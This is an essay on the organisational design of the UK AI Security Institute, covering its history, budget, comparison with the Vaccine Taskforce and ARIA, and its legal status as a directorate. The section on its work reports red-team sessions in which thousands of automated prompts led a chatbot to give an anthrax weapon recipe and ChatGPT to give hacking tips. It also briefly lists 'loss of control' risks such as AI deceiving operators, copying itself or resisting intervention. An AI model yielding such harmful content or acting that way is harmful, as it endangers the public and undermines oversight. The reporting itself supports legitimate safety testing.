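# The organisational design of the UK AI Security Institute as a startup in government

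## What is the UK AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them to the public. They also research ways to make these systems safer and report their findings to ministers. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was not created by an Act of Parliament and has no legal identity separate from the ministry that houses it. That ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister.

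### What the institute does

Much of the testing is trying to get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The New York Times described one such session in May 2026, in a report that The Indian Express also ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Four of the institute's experts, working as a red team (people who play the attacker), asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading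 model it had tested. DSIT put the number of models at more than 30 in its annual report for 2025 to 2026.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT's founding paper for the institute, sets out the official case for doing this work in government. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. DSIT gave the new institute three jobs: testing, basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT included the third job because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell one another, and developers had no clear channel for telling the government anything. It thought the institute could be a go-between that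 all of them trusted.

The founding paper also listed four areas for the early tests: help for people who mean harm, for instance with cyberattacks or biological weapons; the effect of AI on society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of a system's own safeguards; and "loss of control", meaning a system that can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to step in. The government dropped bias in 2025, though the institute's June 2026 research list still included the influence of AI on people's views and society's resilience to it. The institute also gives away some of its testing software, above all a framework called Inspect, and funds outside researchers.

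The institute is not a regulator. DSIT's founding paper ruled that out, and added that the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Its tests have no pass mark, and no law obliges a company to submit a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. If its red team finds that an unreleased model will explain how to make anthrax, the institute can tell the company and ministers, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

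### Some Whitehall vocabulary

Whitehall is the London street where many ministries have stood, and the name also refers to central government. A secretary of state heads each *ministry* (officially a "department"). The prime minister appoints and can dismiss this politician, who answers to Parliament for the ministry's work. Junior *ministers*, also politicians, oversee parts of that work; in 2026 Kanishka Narayan was the minister for AI. *Civil servants* are the permanent officials who do the work. They are politically neutral, normally win their posts in open competition, and stay when ministers leave.

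In October 2026, the AI Security Institute still called itself "a directorate" of DSIT on its home page. A *directorate* is a division of a ministry run by a senior civil servant. It may have its own name, logo and website, but it is not a separate legal entity, so its contracts are legally the ministry's.

An *arm's-length body* does government work at some distance from ministers, though the distance varies widely. It usually has its own chief executive and often its own board and accounts. In the reorganisation of July 2026, for example, the government announced a new agency to run services such as civil service recruitment and security vetting at arm's length. The government can also bring such work back into a ministry, as when it decided in 2025 to fold the UK Space Agency and BDUK (which oversees the building of broadband networks) into DSIT (DSIT, 2026). Some arm's-length bodies are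 also *statutory bodies*, which means that an Act of Parliament created them and sets their duties and powers, and that changing them generally takes Parliament's consent. By contrast, a prime minister can move a directorate from one ministry to another simply by deciding to. Whitehall calls this a *machinery-of-government change*, and the institute went through one in 2026.

### From taskforce to institute

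The institute grew out of a smaller, more temporary unit. Sunak and his technology secretary announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. A foundation model is a large AI system that can serve many purposes. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became the taskforce's chair in June. In September it changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. The startup label is at least as old as the institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, a news story for the trade publication Civil Service World, called the taskforce a "government start-up" whose aim was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

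On 2 November 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth remained chair, the taskforce's outside advisers became the institute's, and its researchers formed the core of the new staff. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI industry and capabilities, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. The institute therefore had a narrower purpose than the taskforce and was not responsible for promoting the technology it was testing.

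Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. ADS, a trade body, reposted the announcement as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change.

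In July 2026 the institute changed ministries. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the decision on 21 July. A day later, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* specified that the Cabinet Office would take over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the institute. It also announced an AI Taskforce within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The new taskforce works on the government's overall AI strategy and is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, despite the similar name.

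| Period | Name | Ministry | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | Rishi Sunak |
| September to November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | Rishi Sunak |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Rishi Sunak, then Keir Starmer |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Keir Starmer |
| Since July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham |

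GOV.UK listed the AI Security Institute under the Cabinet Office on 18 November 2026, but the institute's own website still named DSIT at the foot of the page on 1 December, more than four months after the government announced the ministry's end. The institute's leadership also changed, from an interim director in June 2026 to two directors by the end of November. They briefed the prime minister on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published on 30 November.

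### Size and money

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's "about" page gave its funding as £66 million per financial year and its technical staff as more than 100. The institute also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff is probably well above 100, although The New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees in all a month earlier. The institute has grown quickly. An older text still on its website in early 2026 gave the number as "over 30 technical staff".

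The institute's funding goes back to a promise in the founding paper. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and it undertook to continue the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual sum for the rest of the decade, provided the institute kept showing that it needed that much. In October 2026, ahead of the budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the June figure of £66 million a year, but the article did not give the period over which the institute is to spend it, so the two figures can't simply be added. The New York Times had earlier reported £360 million in government backing, which can only be a sum over several years.

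The institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Large-scale tests and safety research use a lot of computing power, and the institute has priority access to public computing facilities in which the government is investing more than £1.5 billion.

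### "Like a startup in the government"

The institute explains its design in a single sentence on the June 2026 page. The sentence begins "We designed AISI like a startup in the government" and gives the purpose as combining the state's authority with the private sector's expertise and agility. A startup is usually a young company that tries to grow fast on investors' money before its product has proved itself. The institute has no investors and nothing to sell, so the comparison must be about how it hires and works.

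The rest of the page fills in what the institute means by it:

- People from outside the civil service hold senior posts. The page names leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and technology investment, alongside others from the intelligence agency GCHQ and the national security world.
- It has what it calls the resources to "move fast": the annual budget with long-term commitments behind it, the computing power, access to models before release, and more than £15 million to give out in grants.
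- It has the backing of No 10, meaning the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street.
- It has the authority of government.

These are the institute's own claims, from a page meant partly to attract recruits and partners, and some are more solid than others. The budget and the outside hires are easy to check, but the list of leaders soon went out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that the chief technology officer was stepping back from that post. Access to models depends on the companies. Backing from No 10 depends on the prime minister, and the institute is already on its third. Authority is the vaguest claim, because the institute cannot order a company to do anything. The word must mean something looser, perhaps its access to state secrets and the influence that a government's name has in negotiations.

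In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with drawing first-rate technical people into government on lower pay than companies offer, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They also point out that it relies on the developers' goodwill. By their account, the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished reviewing them, and access was restored only after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. As a directorate within a ministry, the institute also has no say in whether it is reorganised. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned in July 2026 that reorganisations of this kind use up time and energy and lead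 to a loss of focus.

The institute has become close to the prime minister, as events on 30 November 2026 showed. Burnham had been talking to the institute over the preceding days, and he quoted a letter from it when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI on its current course could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Few research organisations of about a hundred scientists get a hearing like that. The institute published the letter that afternoon at the prime minister's request,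 according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside whether it would have done so unasked.

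## Where does the British "startup in government" come from?

Prime ministers had been setting up small teams to get around Whitehall's slowness for more than a decade before Sunak announced the 2023 taskforce. These teams were usually led by an outsider and backed by a powerful politician. Sunak's government named only the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as its model. The others are also relevant because they show what tends to happen to units of this kind, and because two of them overlapped with the AI taskforce.

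### Nudges, websites and data

David Cameron's government set up the Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office in 2010. People soon called it the "Nudge Unit" because it used findings from psychology to improve things like the wording of tax reminders. Its head, David Halpern, was an academic psychologist who had worked in Tony Blair's strategy unit, and he began with a staff of about seven. Cameron supported the team, and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, chaired its steering board. The government would close the team after two years unless it had earned back ten times its cost. It met that target, and in 2014 it left the civil service and became a company owned jointly by the government, the charity Nesta and its employees. As a company, it could set its own pay and sell its advice abroad. Nesta bought out the other owners in 2021.

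The Government Digital Service started in the Cabinet Office in 2011 with the hard job of changing how other ministries worked. Its first head, Mike Bracken, had run digital development at The Guardian. He hired designers and programmers, who built GOV.UK to replace the separate websites of ministries and agencies. Bracken reached Cameron through Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister. Maude also gave the service power over large IT projects. Ministries needed the Cabinet Office's permission for them, and Bracken's staff vetted the requests. Both men left their posts in 2015. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded in 2019 that the government's digital work had lost momentum since Maude left. A new office took over digital strategy in 2021, and DSIT merged it back into the service in 2025.

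Boris Johnson's government put a data science team into 10 Downing Street in 2020. Like the rest of the prime minister's office, it was legally part of the Cabinet Office. Laura Gilbert, who had a doctorate in particle physics and had worked in finance and medical technology, ran the team, which brought in outside technologists on fixed-term fellowships. The AI taskforce used it almost at once. Its first progress report named the Downing Street team as its partner in getting computing power for its researchers (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

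Gilbert also led the Incubator for AI, another Cabinet Office team. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced it in November 2023, the same month as the AI Safety Institute. The incubator hired engineers to write AI tools for civil servants, so that ministries would not have to buy everything from suppliers. It moved to DSIT in 2024 and became part of the Government Digital Service in January 2025.

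### The Vaccine Taskforce

The Vaccine Taskforce began in April 2020 as a unit of the business ministry, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), with no legal identity of its own. At first it consisted of two boards, one of civil servants and one of outside scientists and manufacturing experts gathered by the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance. BEIS had also handed part of the work to a management consultancy. In May Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who built and invested in biotech companies, as chair. She relaunched the taskforce under a single steering group, with industry experts she chose herself and civil servants with the specific skills it needed.

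Bingham had never worked with government, and she set conditions before she took the job. She explained them in sworn evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025):

- A direct line to the prime minister. The business and health ministries were at odds, and without his authority she expected ministers and officials to interfere. She told the inquiry that this condition had been "worth its weight in gold".
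- A place in the business ministry, because the job was to strike deals with manufacturers.
- Fast decisions and a dedicated budget. She had heard that a spending request could go round several departments, reach the Treasury, get a no and start again.
- A term of only six months. Her firm had just raised a new fund, and its investors could suspend it if she stayed away. She worked unpaid.
- Approval of all public communications in advance, because she feared leaks.

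The steering group could not spend money; it made recommendations and ministers decided. Bingham, the taskforce's chair, did not answer to BEIS, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. A senior official, the "senior responsible owner", was responsible for the taskforce's performance and reported to the ministry's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending. So Bingham could set the strategy and take a dispute to the prime minister, while BEIS stayed responsible for the money. Officials did not agree the details of the senior responsible owner's job until November 2020, after the government had signed four vaccine contracts.

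The government sped up decisions by changing how it approved proposals. The Treasury raised the amount BEIS could commit to one investment on its own from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit on commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. Investments above £150 million went to a new panel of four ministers, from the business and health ministries, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, who could decide together. BEIS's investment committee reviewed the taskforce's proposals in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks. Every proposal still needed a full business case and the accounting officer's assessment.

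The higher limits can't explain the first deals, though. The Treasury raised its limit in September 2020, and the taskforce had already struck five of its seven provisional deals by the end of August, according to the dates in the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). The early speed most likely came from the team's expertise and the prime minister's attention.

By December 2020 the taskforce had about 200 full-time-equivalent staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service. Some joined through introductions from industry advisers. The National Audit Office counted 38 people who had declared at least one conflict of interest. Bingham had to leave several boards, and one of her firm's funds had to stop trading in the life sciences for a long time. She told the inquiry that civil servants had done the contracting, project management and diplomacy very well, and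 she did not think outsiders alone explained the taskforce's success.

Bingham also kept the taskforce's job narrow. It was listed as the "Vaccine and Therapeutics Taskforce" on the agenda for its first meeting, but she found the ministries fighting over treatments and too many people already involved, so she turned down most of the work on treatments. She made an exception for antibodies to protect people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine. She told the inquiry's lawyer that the taskforce had not succeeded in making those antibodies available.

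The taskforce got very good results on vaccines. Its advisers had put the chance of any one candidate working at between 5% and 10%, so it bought seven, of four different types. All seven eventually won approval in Britain. On 8 December 2020 a British patient became the first person in any Western country to receive an approved Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial. To achieve this, the government had to risk losing money. By that date it had paid £914 million up front under five contracts, two of which allowed no refund if the vaccine failed. The Treasury had approved a £5.2 billion programme, in July according to the UK government or in September according to the auditors.

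The evidence on why the Vaccine Taskforce worked comes largely from people with a stake in it. The government's review of its own programme credited outside expertise, quick approvals, close work with suppliers and weekly meetings with the prime minister. *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce* (Carroll, Van-Tam and colleagues, 2024) also praised the model, but it presents the views of the taskforce's own senior members. The National Audit Office was independent, but it did not assess whether the spending was good value. The most detached assessment came in April 2026 from Heather Hallett, chair of the Covid-19 inquiry. Her *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* called the work of the temporary taskforces excellent, but listed it as one of several causes, alongside decades of earlier research, Britain's strength in clinical trials and a regulator willing to work in new ways.

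The taskforce's later record was much less impressive. Johnson had also asked for lasting capacity to make vaccines, and when the inquiry asked Bingham how she had done on that goal, she answered "Very modestly". She had left plans, but thought nobody in government was responsible for carrying them out. The taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health ministries in August 2021 and closed in September 2022. Vaccine buying became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency, and the manufacturing work went to the Office for Life Sciences, another joint unit. The taskforce had also put public money into the Oxfordshire manufacturing centre, whose board decided earlier in 2022 to sell it to a multinational company.

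Balls (2021) reported in the Spectator article *Secrets of the Vaccine Taskforce's success* that ministers already saw the taskforce as a model in February 2021, less than a year after it began. A contributor to *Mission Possible* (2023), a report on the lessons of the pandemic, complained that a more "insular" approach run by civil servants had replaced the taskforce model for vaccines. The contributor also noted that the government was copying the model for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction.

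### What the AI taskforce copied

Artificial intelligence joined that list in March 2023, when the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce as part of a wider policy review. On 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers funded it and said it would follow the Vaccine Taskforce's model. They repeated the comparison on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and promised "the same agility and delegated authority", the latter meaning the power to make decisions without asking others first.

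| | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | AI taskforce, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Kate Bingham, biotech investor | Ian Hogarth, startup founder and technology investor |
| Chair reported to | The prime minister | The prime minister and the technology secretary |
| Home | BEIS | DSIT |
| Senior official | Nick Elliott, from the army and the private sector | Ollie Ilott, from the prime minister's private office |
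| First budget | £5.2 billion | £100 million |
| Spending rules | Raised limits and a panel of ministers | The same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT |

The new taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce most closely in its choice of chair. Like Bingham, Hogarth came from venture capital and had to deal with his investments first. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Both taskforces had an expert advisory board, but the new one included intelligence officials as well as scientists. Hogarth's line to the prime minister was a little weaker than Bingham's, since he also reported to a cabinet minister.

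The taskforce got its single mission later. In April the government wanted it to build national capability in AI, spread the use of AI through the economy, start pilots in public services within six months and make the technology safe. This was closer to an industrial strategy than to Bingham's brief. By June the emphasis was on safety research ahead of the summit Britain would host that autumn. By September the mission had narrowed to evaluating frontier models, with the summit, eight weeks away, as the deadline.

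The government did not copy the Vaccine Taskforce's spending rules. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" in a progress report, which also stated in a background note that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The ministry's top civil servant was its accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the usual Treasury controls and rules on conflicts of interest applied. The £100 million was set aside for the taskforce, but DSIT accounted for it like any other money. The taskforce had no panel of ministers and no higher spending limit. Perhaps it did not need them, because a team that mostly pays salaries and buys computing time rarely has to commit £150 million at short notice. Still, "the same delegated authority" was an exaggeration, and an odd one, since Bingham's steering group had no authority to spend either.

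The taskforce started quickly. Hogarth reported in September that DSIT had employed a single frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June, and that eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of collective experience. In the second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, he put the figure at 150 years by 30 October, with 11 partner organisations. Hogarth chose this measure himself, and it reflects the team's staffing rather than its results. It does show that the borrowed features worked for recruitment, the taskforce's first need.

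The startup language remained in use after the taskforce. A later progress report on the AI Security Institute's website described the "vision of a startup inside the government" and left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

### ARIA took the slow route

The government had recently tried a very different way of protecting a new science body from Whitehall, asking Parliament for a law instead of putting a team inside a ministry. The body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds risky, ambitious research on the model of the American defence agency DARPA. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had pushed for it.

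The March 2020 budget promised at least £800 million for such an agency. In February 2021 the Commons science committee complained that the plan was still a brand in search of a product, and a week later, on 19 February, the government formally announced ARIA. Ministers introduced the bill to create it on 2 March 2021, and the bill became law on 24 February 2022. The first choice for chief executive, Peter Highnam of DARPA, withdrew before he started. The job went to Ilan Gur, an American scientist who had founded a fellowship programme for research entrepreneurs, and Matt Clifford, the co-founder of a startup investment company, became chair. ARIA legally came into existence on 25 January 2023, just over 23 months after it was announced. The AI taskforce became a permanent institute less than eight months after it was first announced in March 2023.

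In return for the wait, ARIA got freedoms that none of the Whitehall teams had. It can set its own pay, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 exempted it from the procurement rules that bind most public bodies. MPs and transparency campaigners strongly criticised ministers' decision to keep it outside the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act passed, and even then they need Parliament's approval. It has no direct line to the prime minister and was designed to work without one.

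ARIA and the AI taskforce involved some of the same people. Clifford advised the prime minister on the taskforce while the government looked for its chair, and then became vice-chair of its advisory board. So the people setting up the taskforce knew the statutory route well, but the summit due in November 2023 left no time for an Act of Parliament on ARIA's timetable.

### Why these units fade

A unit that depends on a politician's support tends to lose its power when the politician leaves or turns to something else. The Government Digital Service is one example, and Blair's delivery unit is an older one. He set it up in 2001 to press ministries to meet targets such as those for hospital waiting times. In a 2014 study for the Institute for Government, Nehal Panchamia and Peter Thomas traced much of its influence to regular meetings where Blair himself questioned ministers about their progress.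 Cameron's government closed it in 2010.

Success can also end a unit. Once buying vaccines had become routine, a health agency could do it, and a special taskforce was hard to justify. The digital service had a related problem as it grew, and the National Audit Office found in 2017 that it had struggled to redefine its role. A small team that does things differently has a clear identity, but that identity gets harder to keep as the team grows and other ministries hire their own programmers.

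Distance from the rest of government also has drawbacks, even when it works. After Bingham's changes in June 2020, Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained that the taskforce's senior groups sometimes lacked anyone who knew how to get vaccines to patients. The National Audit Office found that the organisations with the most experience of this were not regularly represented at senior level until September, though the English health service insisted that the taskforce had consulted it regularly. By August, three separate boards were planning the rollout, and the health secretary had to put one person in charge.

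### The sceptics and the reply

One objection to copying the Vaccine Taskforce is that its conditions were exceptional. It had billions of pounds, a goal that anyone could check, suppliers with strong commercial reasons to deliver, and the support of everyone in government. A unit that studies the risks of AI has a small budget and no clear end point, and the companies it deals with gain little from giving it access. In a 2021 lecture that ConservativeHome published, Bingham herself asked whether lessons from "wartime" would also hold for "peacetime" government.

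Sceptics can also point to NHS Test and Trace, a very similar programme that went badly. Johnson's government launched it in May 2020 to run contact tracing, and its chair, Dido Harding, also came from business and reported to the prime minister. Its budget was £37 billion over two years, many times the Vaccine Taskforce's. In March 2021 the Public Accounts Committee could find no clear evidence of how effective it had been. An outside chair, a line to the prime minister and plenty of money are evidently not enough. This seems to me the most damaging point against the model, because politicians who copy it tend to choose the features that are easiest to announce. Features that probably mattered more, such as knowing the industry and being able to judge its products, take longer to acquire.

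Defenders of the model reply that the alternative is worse. Bingham argued that a civil service that hires consultants whenever it needs expertise never builds its own. She wanted a permanent team of experts, as in defence, where the government considers which weapons to buy before an invasion. Hallett came to a similar view. She wants pandemic plans to include the rapid creation of specialist taskforces, and warned the government not to let the capability "wither". On this view, the mistake was closing the Vaccine Taskforce. Sunak avoided repeating it with the AI taskforce, at least formally, by making it a permanent institute in November 2023.

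Others would go further and give such units legal or administrative power over ministries. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an article about the 2026 AI Taskforce, cites the Vaccine Taskforce and its "sweeping powers" as a model, and argues that the new body should be able to give orders to departments that delay progress. Bingham's testimony doesn't support that description of the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020. She had a prime minister who kept asking about vaccines, and ministers who approved what her team recommended. Among these earlier units, the digital service came closest to having power over other ministries, through its right to vet IT spending, but that did not keep it influential for long after Maude left.

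## What does it mean to be a directorate and not an arm's-length body?

Like the Vaccine Taskforce before it, the institute has no legal identity separate from its ministry, although it has its own name, chair, advisory board and website, and an office in California. This hardly matters for most of its daily work, but it does when someone has to sign a contract, take the blame for a mistake or decide whether to publish something awkward.

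### The legal position

Only a legal person can sign a contract, own property, employ people or go to court. Human beings, companies and corporations set up by Acts of Parliament are legal persons, but a directorate is not. A ministry usually acts in law through the secretary of state at its head, because that office is a "corporation sole", a legal person that continues when its holder leaves. So before July 2026, if the institute bought computing time or agreed terms with an AI company, the technology secretary was legally the party to the deal, and anyone who wanted to sue over a mistaken evaluation would have had to sue the technology secretary.

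Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that the first three agreements with AI companies were "hugely complex" to negotiate because of commercial, intellectual property and security issues. A company that signs one is sharing its secrets with a ministry whose other officials may be trying to persuade it to build a data centre. The institute's legal form as a directorate doesn't separate those officials from the testers, so any barrier has to come from the terms of the agreement or the ministry's internal rules.

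The institute's permanent staff are civil servants employed by the ministry. Under the Civil Service Code, they must give ministers advice based on the evidence and must not ignore inconvenient facts. They must also not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. The code therefore protects researchers' advice to ministers more than their freedom to speak publicly.

Officials take most of the decisions in a ministry, but in law those decisions are the minister's. The Court of Appeal settled this in 1943, after a civil servant requisitioned a factory for the war effort from a food manufacturer called Carltona. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. Lord Greene held that ministers could not decide everything in person, that an official's decision counted as the minister's, and that the minister answered for it to Parliament.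 The institute's director can therefore run it from day to day, and the minister can step in on any decision at any time.

Finally, no Act lists what the institute has to do. DSIT set out the institute's tasks in the founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament but which did not need a vote. The paper gave the institute three initial "core functions" and left it free to adjust its activities as the field changed. DSIT also promised in the paper that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with governments, companies and the public, but a minister could legally decide that it should share nothing.

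The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has a much firmer legal basis. A 2011 Act requires it to make forecasts at least twice a year and to work objectively, transparently and impartially. The Act also gives it complete discretion over how it does this.

### Five legal forms

The Cabinet Office's *Public bodies*, a guidance page for ministries, divides arm's-length bodies into three types. An *executive agency*, such as the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), has its own management but is legally part of a ministry. A *non-departmental public body*, such as the Environment Agency, works outside any ministry, within a framework that ministers set. A *non-ministerial department*, such as the tax authority HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), is a government department without its own minister.

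A government-owned company can also be an arm's-length body. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* explains that "company" describes how an organisation is incorporated, while "arm's-length body" describes its relationship with government. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, is both a company owned by the Ministry of Defence and a non-departmental public body.

Directorates don't appear in this scheme because they are ordinary parts of a ministry. The closest match in the Cabinet Office guidance is "offices and taskforces", which are distinct teams inside a ministry that usually work on a specific project and last less than three years. A minister can set one up without legislation, civil servants staff it, and it has no accounts of its own. The Cabinet Office describes such teams as easier to create than public bodies and under "far more direct ministerial control".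 Some have a non-executive chair, usually appointed by a minister, so the institute's chair isn't evidence that it is legally independent. The description fits the institute well except for the time limit, since the institute turned three in November 2026 and DSIT had called it permanent from its first day.

The table compares how the forms usually work, but individual bodies vary, especially where an Act makes special rules. The publication column reflects general practice because the Cabinet Office's classification does not cover publication.

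| Form | Legal identity | Who appoints the head | Who employs staff | Who answers for money | Who decides publication | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate (the institute) | None; part of the ministry | The minister or a senior official | The ministry, as civil servants | The ministry's accounting officer | The minister, or officials in the minister's name | The minister or the prime minister |
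| Executive agency (DVLA) | None; part of the ministry | The minister, after a civil service competition | The ministry, as civil servants | The chief executive, under the ministry's accounting officer | The chief executive, but the minister can overrule | The minister, subject to central approval; Parliament too if an Act requires the agency |
| Non-departmental public body (Environment Agency) | Usually its own | Ministers choose the chair; the board usually chooses the chief executive and consults them | The body, as public servants | The chief executive | The body, within its founding rules | Parliament if an Act created it, otherwise ministers |
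| Non-ministerial department (HMRC) | Usually its own | Ministers, usually through appointments to the board | The department, as civil servants | The department's own accounting officer | The department, within any Act that governs it | Parliament if an Act created it, otherwise the prime minister |
| Government-owned company (AWE) | Its own, under company law | The board, or the minister as shareholder | The company | The chief executive and directors | The directors, within any agreement with the minister | The minister as shareholder, by closing or selling it |

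An executive agency has its own chief executive, targets and accounts, but a minister can still give it orders because it is legally part of the minister's department. If a body is a separate legal person, the minister has only the powers set out in its founding documents. The Institute for Government notes that government expects some of these separate bodies to scrutinise and criticise it when appropriate, and many have their own boards to support them.

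### Would the institute pass the tests?

Ministries can't set up arm's-length bodies whenever they like. Under the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, a new one is a "last resort", for when no other way of doing the work will serve. The ministry has to write a fully costed business case and get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, before it announces anything. The work must also meet at least one of three tests:

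- It is technical and needs outside expertise.
- It needs absolute political impartiality, and people need to be able to see that it has it.
- It has to establish facts or figures with integrity, and so needs independence from ministers.

The process had not changed by March 2026, when Turley (2026), in *Arms Length Bodies*, answered a parliamentary question about it for the Cabinet Office. Since July, the institute has been part of the ministry that enforces the tests.

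The institute easily meets the expertise test. It needs people who know how frontier models work, and when DSIT set it up nearly all of them worked for AI companies or universities. But the institute's history weakens the argument for a separate body, because it hired more than 100 technical staff without becoming one. Meeting the test allows an arm's-length body to do the work, but doesn't show that a ministry can't.

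Impartiality is harder to judge. When the institute tells the public how dangerous a company's model is, people need to believe that neither politics nor an investment deal has influenced the result. But much of its work is private advice to ministers about national security, and governments want their own staff to give it, as they do in defence. Civil servants are already supposed to be impartial between political parties. Whether the institute meets this test depends mostly on which audience comes first, the public or ministers.

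The strongest argument for making the institute an arm's-length body is that it needs to establish facts independently. An evaluation tries to find out what a model can do, and its value depends on nobody having pressed for a particular result. The OBR exists for roughly this reason, because chancellors used to publish their own forecasts and critics suspected them of optimism. A technology secretary who wants AI investment has a similar interest in good news. The institute probably passes the test as worded, though a sceptic would reply that its findings go first to a company that can fix the fault, while the OBR's figures feed into public decisions about tax and spending.

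A proposal that passed would still have to explain why the ministry can't do the work itself, which is the next question in the Cabinet Office guidance. The guidance quotes Treasury advice that helps the case for a separate body. The advice lists "demonstrating the integrity of independent assessment" and building a specialist identity for a professional skill as good reasons to create one. But it also warns that a body's form doesn't determine its independence, which comes from specifying how the body is to operate. Following that advice, the ministry could leave the institute where it is and publish a rule about who decides when to release its findings.

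Creating a new arm's-length body has since become politically harder. In April 2025 the government began reviewing every existing one, on the presumption that each would be closed, merged or returned to its ministry unless someone could justify keeping it. The Cabinet Office's *Hundreds of quangos to be examined for potential closure* set out four principles for the review, which Turley confirmed also apply to new bodies. One is that ministers should control policy of national importance, which suits a directorate. Another is that independent advice should come from arm's length where there is a clear justification, which suits a separate body. In the same announcement, the government said earlier reforms had stalled because so many bodies rest on legislation that is difficult to change. Such legislation protects a body from reform, and a directorate doesn't have that protection.

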